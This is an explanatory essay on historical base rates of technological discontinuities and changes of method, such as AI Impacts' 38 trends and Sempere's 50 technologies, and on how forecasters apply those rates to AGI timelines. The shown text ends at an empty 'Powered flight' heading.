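# Base rates of breakthroughs in technology and their use in AI forecasting

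## What counts as a breakthrough, and what a base rate can measure

A base rate is how often something happens in a set of comparable cases, before anyone considers the details of the case at hand. Insurers use base rates of house fires and doctors use base rates of relapse, and both have many past cases to count. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to do the same for breakthroughs by looking at how ships, drugs, computer chips and earlier AI programs improved. Some improvements came from scaling, which means making an existing method bigger or giving it more money, data or computation. Others came only after failed attempts and a change of method, which means a new working principle, material or design approach.

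Much of the interest in these numbers comes from a dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Today's leading systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, and nearly all of them use the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017. Some researchers doubt that this approach will lead to AGI. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) but not language models, and Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems that scaling supposedly cannot solve: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. On this view, AGI must wait for solutions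 to these problems, and it is hard to predict when they will come.

Concluding from this that AGI is too far off to worry about requires another premise, namely that changes of method usually take decades. The blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* grants for the sake of argument that language models will fall short, but rejects the conclusion because their successor might arrive within a few years. The unpredictability of basic research also does little to support the pessimist's case, because not knowing how long the six problems will take is no reason to think they will take long. A record of how long similar advances took in the past, and how often they were needed, would help more. To compile one, people first have to agree on what to count.

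### Three meanings of a jump

People use "jump" and "breakthrough" for at least three different events. One is a discontinuity, which is progress that arrives at once and far ahead of the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to reach the same point. The research group AI Impacts used this unit in its count of abrupt jumps.

A lasting change in the rate of progress can happen without a sudden jump. Suppose some measure of performance used to double every four years and now doubles every two. After one year, performance is only 19% higher than it would have been on the old trend, a difference an observer could easily mistake for noise. After twenty years, it is 32 times higher.

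A change of method, meaning a change in how a technology works, may not show up on a graph of its performance. Suppose lamp makers double the light they get from a watt of power every ten years. For the first forty years they use hot wires. As wires near their limit, the lamp makers switch to glowing crystals. The first crystals are about as efficient as the best wires, and efficiency keeps doubling every ten years, so the trend stays smooth even though the physics inside the lamp is entirely new.

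Conversely, a record can jump without a new idea. Suppose a club computes the digits of a mathematical constant and doubles its record every two years. A company then lends the club a data centre, and the members use last year's program to reach 32 times the old record. That is five doublings at once, which would normally take about ten years.

So a forecaster who knows that discontinuities are rare still knows little about how often technologies change method. This is easy to miss because innovation researchers use "discontinuity" in other senses. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) finds three concepts of a "technological discontinuity" in earlier work, none of which requires a break in a measured trend: an important invention, an invention that belongs to a new paradigm, and an invention that combines unconventional knowledge.

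### Paradigms, and how big a change has to be

To distinguish a new method from an improved version of an old one, economists of innovation often start from Giovanni Dosi's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), which applied Thomas Kuhn's idea of a scientific paradigm to engineering. A technological paradigm is a shared method, with its problems and ways of solving them, and ordinary progress follows a "trajectory" within it. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, give the example of the aeroplane, where engineers keep improving the same few characteristics, such as speed, range and take-off weight, along fairly regular paths even when prices change. Cimoli and Dosi expect breaks in that regularity to accompany radical changes in the underlying knowledge. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial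 Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, call any advance along a trajectory "normal", however large or fast, and keep "radical" for innovations linked to a change of paradigm. The concept of a paradigm remains loose. Dosi had no model that could predict which paradigm would emerge, as the STEPS Centre, a British research centre, notes in its summary of the 1982 paper. Von Tunzelmann and colleagues wrote in 2008 that researchers do not yet "fully understand what technological paradigms are", a line that *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) repeats.

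A new paradigm can also change which measurements matter. Engineers who worked with thermionic valves, the glass tubes of early electronics, cared a great deal about heat loss. Dosi and Nelson point out that with solid-state components, heat loss mattered less and miniaturization far more. Whether the switch looks like a jump therefore depends partly on which quantity one plots.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort AI advances into incremental "business-as-usual" research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs", and "paradigm shifts". Their example of a standard breakthrough is the first reasoning models of 2024, language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Their example of a paradigm shift is the pretrained transformer. They apply the scale to a definition of AGI built on ten human abilities, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its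 GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. They thought most of the remaining gaps looked like business as usual. For example, scores on part of a spatial-reasoning test had risen from 43.8% to 70.8% in fifteen months, against a human average of 88.9%. The exception was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience after training, on which both models scored zero. They thought a standard breakthrough would probably be enough to close that gap. Khoja put the chance of a score above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, and later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

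The scale helps people state what they expect, but it relies on examples. Khoja and Hiscott do not say how to measure the difference between grades or count how often each occurs. Past advances are also much easier to grade than unsolved problems, because grading an unsolved problem requires guessing what the solution will look like. Khoja and Hiscott argue for the middle grade because the big AI companies are working hard on memory, and because Dario Amodei, who runs one of them, sees many promising ideas close to existing ones. His view is some evidence, though he has a stake in the answer.

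There is also no natural size at which a change becomes a new method. Reasoning models are still transformers, so whether they count as new depends on how finely one divides methods. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* handles this with a family tree. It lists six landmarks on the way to current chatbots: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. A forecaster can then ask how far back AGI and today's models would share an ancestor. A sceptic who thinks the field went wrong with the transformer in 2017 is calling for a smaller change than one who would give up neural networks, so the two should use different base rates. Counting every entry on the list gives six changes in about seventy years, while counting only neural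 networks and deep learning gives two.

### Reference classes and the outside view

The advice to forecast from base rates owes much to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguished what a forecaster knows about a particular case from what is known about outcomes in similar cases. People rely on the first and neglect the second. One result is the "planning fallacy", the habit of underestimating how long a project will take even after years of missed deadlines. In a typical case, the builders of the Channel Tunnel promised trains in June 1993 for 4.9 billion pounds, but Buehler (1994) reported a new opening date of May 1994 and an expected cost of at least 10 billion.

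In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls working with a team in the 1970s on a school curriculum and textbook about decision making. After a year, he and the other members privately estimated how much longer they needed, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated their own team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he made his own optimistic estimate. The team finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the textbook.

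The members of the curriculum team based their estimates on the plan and their progress so far, which Kahneman calls the inside view. The outside view starts from a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the base rate, which here is the other curriculum teams. Kahneman concedes that the close match in this case was a fluke and proves nothing about the method. The general argument is that a well-chosen class gives the forecaster a figure in roughly the right range, which knowledge of the case can then adjust.

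Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a rule for the size of the adjustment. The forecaster starts at the class average and moves toward her own estimate by a fraction equal to the correlation between past predictions of this kind and their outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If she can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, the correlation can be roughly estimated as 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Her corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. By the same reasoning, if the correlation is ρ, her range should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, so a correlation of 0.4 justifies a range only 8% narrower. Kahneman and Tversky presented these as suggestions and did not test them systematically.

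The method's inventors acknowledged that breakthroughs are a hard case for it. One of their examples of a problem with little or no base-rate data is predicting when an effective cure for leukemia will be found. Even where data exist, there are usually several plausible reference classes. A broad class gives a steadier average but may mix things that have little in common, while a narrow one resembles the case better but may hold too few examples to cover what happens next. An AI forecaster faces this trade-off when choosing between all technologies, all software and the history of AI alone.

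One of their remedies, changing the unit of measurement, also works well for technology. Development costs are hard to compare across industries, but the percentages by which projects exceed their budgets can be compared, so they can form a usable reference class. Similarly, expressing a technological jump as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate puts a faster ship and a denser chip on the same scale.

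### How often, per what?

Even when people agree on which cases count as breakthroughs, the base rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a historian follows 20 technologies for 50 years each, or 1,000 technology-years, and finds ten changes of method, each in a different technology. Suppose also that researchers made 200 serious attempts at a new method in that time. The rate is then 50% per technology, 1% per technology-year and 5% per attempt.

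These figures measure different things. The first is the chance that a technology changes method at some point in half a century, and it would be higher if the historian had studied a longer period. The yearly figure is useful for questions with a deadline. Over ten years, it gives a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. The figure per attempt is useful when many groups in a field are trying at once. If AI laboratories make 30 serious attempts in those ten years, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

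The last two answers differ so much because the historian's technologies were attempted once every five years on average, while the imagined laboratories make three attempts a year. Which figure to trust depends on whether effort or the passage of time drives discovery. The 79% figure also depends on attempts failing independently. If all 30 rest on the same mistaken idea, or need the same missing component, they should count as closer to one attempt than to 30.

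### The failures that histories leave out

Another weakness of rates per attempt is that failed attempts are hard to find. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from only the cases that lasted or succeeded because the others have dropped out of sight. A historian who studied only the finished curricula among Fox's examples would find that they took seven to ten years, but would miss the 40% that were never finished and see a success rate of 100%. In the invented history above, if the records of 150 failed attempts had been lost, the historian would count ten successes in 50 attempts and report a rate of 20% instead of the true 5%.

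Lists of landmarks leave out failed attempts by definition. A history traced back from today's chatbots includes only the work that led to them, not the approaches that researchers tried and dropped. Such a list can be used to measure the time between successes, but not the share of attempts that succeeded.

Anecdotes about bad forecasts are subject to a similar selection effect. In October 1903 a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop, and the Wright brothers flew 69 days later. People retell that story because the doubters were wrong, but they rarely retell doubts about machines that nobody ever managed to build, because those stories are duller.

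Leaving out unfinished efforts also biases estimates of waiting times. If a researcher averages only the efforts that have succeeded, the average comes out too short because it misses the longest ones. Unfinished efforts belong in the data as waits of at least the number of years they have lasted so far.

The rate per year and the rate per technology can avoid part of this problem because neither requires a list of failed attempts. They still depend on how the researcher chose the technologies. If the researcher starts from a list of famous breakthroughs, every technology studied will have had one. Choosing the technologies before looking at what happened lets the researcher also count those that had no breakthrough.

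## Counts of abrupt jumps in past technologies

Two counts of abrupt jumps differ most in how their makers chose the cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measured 38 trends, most of them picked because they looked likely to contain a jump. In *Added techprior database* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere judged 50 technologies one by one, taking them from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably did not have jumps in mind. That makes his sample the better one, although AI Impacts had better measurements.

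### How AI Impacts measured a jump

According to its own account of its methods (AI Impacts 2019), AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of possible abrupt jumps from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, personal contacts and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers then looked for quantities they could measure, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and estimated how fast each had been improving. For every new data point, they calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented and subtracted the years that had actually passed.

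Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the machine arrived 95 years earlier than the old trend would have reached 800. AI Impacts would call this a 95-year discontinuity. If the same machine had appeared after a century without progress, the discontinuity would be zero, because the old trend would have reached 800 by then. The method therefore doesn't count a breakthrough that only makes up for a long period of stagnation.

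Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, notes that the longest suspension-bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by just over 500 metres, which is about 134 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the two years that passed gives the 132-year discontinuity listed in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*.

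AI Impacts called a discontinuity "large" if it was worth at least 100 years of progress on the past trend and "moderate" if it was worth 10 to 100, and ignored smaller ones. It called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with an established trend. The second test matters because a noisy or sparse trend has no obvious continuation, so a point can land a century ahead of the best-guess line without being surprising. For book production in Europe, for example, the researchers had one figure for every 50 or 100 years and found four jumps of more than a century, none of them robust.

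### What the 38 trends contained

AI Impacts found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends (53%), at least one large discontinuity in 15 (39%), and at least one that was both large and robust in 12 (32%). It found 88 discontinuities in total, from 63 separate events. Ten events account for all the large robust discontinuities.

The 12 trends are not all independent. One Egyptian pyramid accounts for three of them, because AI Impacts recorded the tallest structure in three ways, and one ship accounts for two, because there are two measures of ship size. The overlap makes little difference. Grouping the trends into AI Impacts' 21 case studies gives nine with a large robust jump, or 43%, and merging the three case studies about crossing the Atlantic gives seven out of 19, or 37%.

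The choice of cases is a much bigger problem. AI Impacts was explicitly looking for jumps, followed no formal procedure for selecting cases, and describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. However, the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

Even in this sample, several famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, partly because treatment had already been improving fast. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the early data are too poor to be sure. Neither of the two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. Still, Grace (2020), summing up the project for AI Impacts in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that jumps were more common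 than she had thought, "though still not that common". Early on, she had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but better suggestions came in later.

Grace reports that large robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, yet supplied about 14% of all the progress in an average trend, because the jumps are rare but very big. The 0.1% is an estimate of the chance that a trend will jump next year. For someone who thinks of AGI as a level on a curve and wants to know whether AI will approach it gradually, the 14% is more relevant, because it is closer to the chance that a trend will reach a particular level through a jump. The biased choice of cases probably inflates both figures.

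The jumps were also unevenly spread. AI Impacts classed 16 of the trends as product features, meaning qualities that are good to have but are not the main point of the product, such as a ship's size or a building's height. These 16 trends had 73 of the 88 discontinuities, an average of 4.6 each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job had two discontinuities between them, neither large. One possible reason, which Grace lists as an open question, is that few people try hard to maximize a side feature, so whoever does can get far ahead. If this is right, the measures of AI that laboratories compete on most fiercely should be among the least likely to jump.

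### The ten events

AI Impacts did not classify its ten largest clear jumps as scaling or changes of method, and Grace left open how often a "new kind of thing" was responsible. The last column below is our judgement, based mostly on her descriptions.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years | Where the jump came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 9,000 | Probably scaling, though also an early use of stone on a colossal scale |
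| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | Scaling |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Change of method (electric signals instead of ships) |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | Better execution of the same method |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 | Probably scaling |
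| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and military loads across the Atlantic | 351 | Change of method (aircraft instead of ships) |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 132 | Both |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | Change of method (nuclear instead of chemical energy) |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of military loads across the Atlantic | about 500 | Change of method (rockets instead of aircraft) |
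| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 | Change of method (a new class of material) |

About half of the ten came from a change of method. The *Great Eastern* is the clearest case of scaling. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought such a ship would be a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Korzekwa (2022) says in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that many records for ships and buildings were set this way, by people who had the means and the desire to build something big with existing methods. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, may be similar. It was inaccurate and fired a small shell, so perhaps armies could have built one earlier but had no reason to.

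Other cases are harder to classify. The George Washington Bridge had nearly twice the span of any earlier bridge, but its deck was also far thinner for its length than usual. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *George Washington Bridge* calls it "a departure in suspension bridge design." Nuclear weapons needed both a newly discovered physical process and the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. YBa2Cu3O7 was an early member of a new family of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Physicists had found the first member a year before, which was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend. The big jump in superconducting temperature, from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero, came from searching the new family.

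Some changes of method produced no jump. Telephone and data companies replaced copper cables under the Atlantic with optical fibre, but AI Impacts found no jump in total cable capacity equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. The count is therefore mainly evidence about whether new methods, if AI needs them, would produce a sudden jump.

The sizes in the table depend heavily on which curve one fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the sizes of the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper until it becomes vertical. On that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early, and no ship of its time could have been much earlier, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, about a decade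 later.

The choice between an exponential and a linear trend matters even more for nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice its power. An early atomic bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per unit of weight. If the earlier trend was exponential, quadrupling every thousand years, the bomb represented about 5,600 years of progress, roughly comparable to AI Impacts' figure of 7,000. If the trend was linear, the bomb represented three million years of progress.

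The choice of quantity can matter just as much. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, the Eiffel Tower of 1889 is about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest freestanding structure still standing. The pyramids had kept the first trend almost flat for thousands of years, and dividing almost any progress by a rate close to zero gives an enormous number of years. The second trend had been rising in the nineteenth century after some old church spires were lost, so the tower stood out less.

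Grace expected further checking to change many details, but said she would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries. That seems plausible for most of the list, because events like the atomic bomb were clearly unusual even without a precise trend for comparison.

### How a threshold turns gradual progress into a jump

Four of the ten events involve the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace thinks such a measure jumps so often because a vehicle's speed doesn't count until it can cross the ocean at all, as the 1919 flight and the intercontinental missile show.

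Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when aeroplanes arrived. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too small a jump for AI Impacts to count. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes improved in both speed and range over the next sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record. All the improvement in speed entered the record at once in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the roughly 1,600 miles in a modified bomber, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

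A threshold produces a jump only if the new method is improving faster than the old one on the quantity being measured while some other shortcoming keeps it from being counted. The longer that shortcoming lasts, the bigger the jump when the new method is first counted. If aeroplanes had gained range sooner, or speed more slowly, the record would have risen more smoothly.

A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to start faster to go further. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at speed *v* and an angle of 45 degrees travels a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its average speed over the ground is *v*/√2, which equals √(*gR*/2). For a distance of 1,600 miles this is about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's rough figure of 7,000. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record of transatlantic crossings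 crossed at 288 knots. So the first ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic was bound to beat the record by a factor of more than twenty, unless aircraft had become enormously faster in the meantime. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots.

Grace points out that anyone who watched rockets improve and knew how range depends on speed could have forecast that the record would jump once rockets could cross an ocean. A forecaster who looked only at the record would have had no warning. The base rate is therefore more useful when combined with a search for methods that are improving quickly but cannot yet compete.

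It is still unclear how often thresholds explain jumps. Nuclear weapons also involve a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, but Grace lists several other possible reasons for that jump. The *Great Eastern* seems to have involved no threshold.

### Jumps and changes of pace

A discontinuity often marks the start of faster progress. In what she calls a quick observation, Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Those 14 are among the 20 trends that had a discontinuity, and at most one of the other 18 trends had a sharp change.

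A large enough acceleration registers as a jump even when nothing in the underlying progress is abrupt. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If a trend switches smoothly from the slower rate to the faster one, the first year at the new rate brings about 14 years of progress at the old rate. Since one year of progress was expected, this would count as a 13-year discontinuity. If the next record comes after three years instead, the discontinuity grows to 39 years.

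The coincidence is useful to forecasters even if it is partly a product of the method, because it suggests that progress may not return to its old rate after a jump. Korzekwa's later essay gives several examples of a new method bringing faster progress. Average crossing speeds doubled over about 300 years under sail, then in about 50 years under steam, and then twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960. Korzekwa's main counterexample is computer hardware, which has improved very steadily through several changes in the underlying technology. The *Great Eastern* is another exception, at least for jumps that come from scaling, because by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

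Korzekwa also noticed that progress had often sped up before a major advance, which reduced or removed the discontinuity he had expected to find. The laser followed other sources of intense light from the 1930s and 1940s, and steamships cut crossing times by a factor of four during the century in which the telegraph and the aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic. He had not systematically tested this or the other patterns he noticed, and he put the chance that at least one of them was mostly wrong at about 50%. If this pattern is real, a change of method will tend to look smaller on a graph than in historical accounts, because progress was already unusually fast in the years just before it.

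### Sempere's fifty technologies

AI Impacts could not estimate how often ordinary technologies jump, because it had looked for unusual ones. Sempere took his 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of articles on the history of technology, which includes aviation, aluminium, condoms and roller coasters. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not.

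For the 32 technologies that had or might have had an abrupt jump, Sempere then graded the jump as big, medium or small. The 12 big ones, or 24% of his full list, were aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (a way of copying DNA). Only a few of these are among AI Impacts' ten events. Sempere counted Gutenberg's press as a big jump, for example, while AI Impacts thought the historical data on books were too uncertain to call the jump robust.

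This approach can include technologies without a good data series, which matters because the technologies with good data may not be typical. However, "big" has no fixed meaning, and the reasons in Sempere's database vary. It includes aluminium because new processes made it cheap, and petroleum because the industry "took off" around 1850, which might describe demand as much as technology. It includes aviation because the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than earlier pioneers. It lists the transistor only as a "maybe", citing the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible, but still counts it towards the 12. One commenter on his results objected that the number of computations a dollar could buy kept growing at practically the same rate around 1959, when the MOSFET was invented.

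The list also has some odd entries, such as perpetual motion machines, which count as a technology without a discontinuity because none of them work. Sempere noted that he hardly knew the field for several others, including chromatography and bladed weapons. He also suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him too quick to see them. Another person reading the same 50 articles could easily count six big jumps or 18.

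### From a share to an annual rate

To estimate a rate per year, Sempere measured how long each technology with a big jump took to have its first one. He counted from the technology's beginning or from 1750, whichever was later, and left out printing, which had jumped about three centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The remaining eleven waits were 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years. They add up to 969 years, an average of 88. Eleven jumps in 969 years is about 1.1% a year, which Sempere rounded to 1%.

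That figure holds only for technologies that do jump. It leaves out the 38 technologies that went through all or part of the same period without a big one, in the same way that an average over finished projects leaves out the abandoned ones. A rough calculation, made here and not by Sempere, puts them back. From 1750 to 2020 is 270 years, so each of the 38 was under observation for at most 270 years, or 10,260 years altogether. Adding the 969 years of waiting gives 11,229 technology-years with 11 jumps:

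11 / 11,229 ≈ 0.1% a year.

This slightly overstates how long the 38 technologies were observed, because some of them began after 1750. Using the starting dates in Sempere's database reduces the total to about 8,600 years and raises the rate to 0.12%, which makes no practical difference.

A technology with a 1% chance of a big jump each year has a 63% chance of one within a century, compared with about 10% if the annual chance is 0.1%. A forecaster who applies the 88-year average wait to a technology that has never jumped implicitly assumes that it eventually will.

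Sempere himself guessed that a third of his 12 big jumps would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter rules, which makes four out of 50, or 8%. He rounded that to a 10% chance that a technology ever has such a jump, then multiplied by 1% a year to get 0.1% a year for a technology if nothing else is known about it. This matches both the rough calculation above and AI Impacts' average of 0.1%, but the agreement is partly luck. The rough calculation covers all 12 big jumps, while Sempere's covers only the third he expected to pass the stricter test. AI Impacts' average covers trends chosen for their jumps, and some of those trends go back thousands of years to periods when progress was very slow.

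All these rates also assume that the chance of a jump stays the same from year to year. Sempere doubted this, noting that there might be a minimum wait after an invention, or that the chance might differ between the inventor's generation and later ones. In his data, the earliest big jump after printing came around 1850, four centuries later, so a rate from the industrial era should not be applied to earlier periods. The rate also may not apply when AI does much of the research, and Sempere noted that one could argue his figures hold only while people do the research.

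### Adjusting the rate for AI

For AI, Sempere raised both numbers, to a 30% chance that it will have a large and robust discontinuity and a rate of perhaps 2% a year if it does. He said he had further information about AI, including that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was perhaps a discontinuity itself. Other commenters disputed the example because GPT-3 had mostly continued a known trend of improvement with size. Sempere said that he had based the figures on his forecasting experience rather than a principled method, and that more thought might change them substantially.

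If AI is a technology that jumps, a rate of 2% a year gives an 18% chance of a jump within ten years. Multiplying by the 30% chance that AI is such a technology gives about 5.5%. With the unadjusted figures, a 10% chance and a rate of 1% a year, the result is just under 1%. Sempere's judgement about AI therefore raised the ten-year figure nearly sixfold, and it affects the result far more than anything in the historical data. AI Impacts made no such adjustment. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), it said it knew of no compelling argument for expecting a large jump in AI beyond the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it considered the question open.

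A researcher from AI Impacts replied to Sempere's count and reconciled it with AI Impacts' figures. AI Impacts' 32% is a share of cases that somebody had suggested as possible jumps and that seemed worth measuring after a first look. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of ordinary technologies that would meet both conditions. Multiplying the two gives just under 8%, almost exactly what Sempere had reached by guessing that a third of his big jumps would hold up.

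The researcher then looked at the eight of Sempere's 50 technologies that AI Impacts had also investigated. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all of them large and robust. Three out of seven is 43%, which suggests that 32% might be too low. But many of Sempere's entries are whole fields, such as robotics, which contain so many technologies that at least one is likely to have jumped at some point even if jumps are very rare. The rate for a single technology could therefore be much lower.

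On this view, the appropriate figure depends on whether AI is more like a single technology or a whole field. The researcher leaned towards treating it as a field, which would make a figure near 43% appropriate, but added that many jumps within AI would hardly matter for safety. For example, a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer is less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics. The 43% also calls for caution because it comes from technologies that Sempere had already picked out as plausible big jumps. Applying it to AI assumes that AI belongs with those 12 technologies rather than the other 38.

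Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to tell the difference. If the true rate were 32%, a sample of eight would contain exactly two jumps 28% of the time and exactly three 27% of the time. He also sorted his 50 technologies into broad and narrow groups and found big jumps in 24% of each (five of 21 broad technologies and seven of 29 narrow ones). Medium jumps were more common in the broad group, at 29% against 10%. His data therefore don't support the idea that breadth explains the big jumps, although the groups are small and he sorted the technologies partly by intuition.

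In a later discussion, another critic accepted 24% as a reasonable chance that a field has a big discontinuity at some point in its history, but noted that debates about AI usually concern a discontinuity around the time AI reaches roughly human-level intelligence. A discontinuity at that particular point must be less likely than one at any time, unless something about that point makes a jump more likely. The same critic expected fewer jumps in fields where many people are already working hard, because they will have found most of the easy improvements. This fits the contrast in AI Impacts' data between side features and main purposes, though neither count tested it directly.

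### Can hindsight make anything look continuous?

A more basic objection is that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress means very little, because a researcher with enough archives and variables to choose from can nearly always find, in hindsight, some quantity that rose smoothly. One commenter on Sempere's count gave the example of the coronavirus pandemic, in which case numbers followed a smooth curve while most people experienced a sudden disaster. Similarly, shipbuilding may have improved gradually in Europe, but the change looked abrupt to the Aztecs. The commenter thought it would be better to ask whether a change was abrupt for other large groups and the decisions they had to make.

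Sempere answered that he had not explained away jumps by looking too closely. He had counted radar as a big discontinuity because its overall progress was so fast, even though it went through several versions in the Second World War, each somewhat better than the last. Radar also passed the commenter's own test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. He added that if he had explained away some jumps, the true share of big ones would be higher than 24%, so his figure would still work as a lower bound.

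The answer is convincing on the specific accusation. Sempere did not look for smooth curves, and he says he was more likely to make the opposite mistake. But that mistake undermines the lower bound, because some of his 12 jumps may not be jumps.

The objection is stronger against AI Impacts, whose method depends on choosing a quantity and a trend line. The hyperbola that nearly removes the *Great Eastern*'s discontinuity is the kind of curve one might find by looking hard enough. But Korzekwa shows that hindsight can also make a jump look bigger. When aircraft first crossed the Atlantic, nobody could tell whether steamships had been improving linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, and at that rate steamships would have needed about 500 years to match the flight. A forecaster in 1919 who thought the trend was exponential would have been wrong by far less.

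Korzekwa distinguishes describing how progress went from working out how well someone could have predicted it at the time. The second telegraph cable, laid in 1866, counts as a 1,335-year discontinuity because the first was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. An engineer of the time would have known that the first cable was a bad one and asked how long it would take to lay a normal one, rather than extrapolating from a trend line.

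AI Impacts mostly chose to describe past progress, partly because the alternative requires guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have known and believed. The 32% and 0.1% are therefore rates of departure from trend lines that researchers drew later. Neither AI Impacts nor Sempere measured how often a well-informed person at the time would have been surprised.

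## Case histories of failed attempts and changes of method

Trend lines show little about what informed people expected or which attempts failed before a new record was set. Histories of single inventions can supply some of this information. The seven cases here are powered flight, the Atlantic telegraph, penicillin, the laser, high-temperature superconductors, the first nuclear weapon and fusion power. For each one, it helps to ask how long people had been trying, how many attempts failed, whether success came from scaling or a change of method, and what experts believed just beforehand.

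### Powered flight

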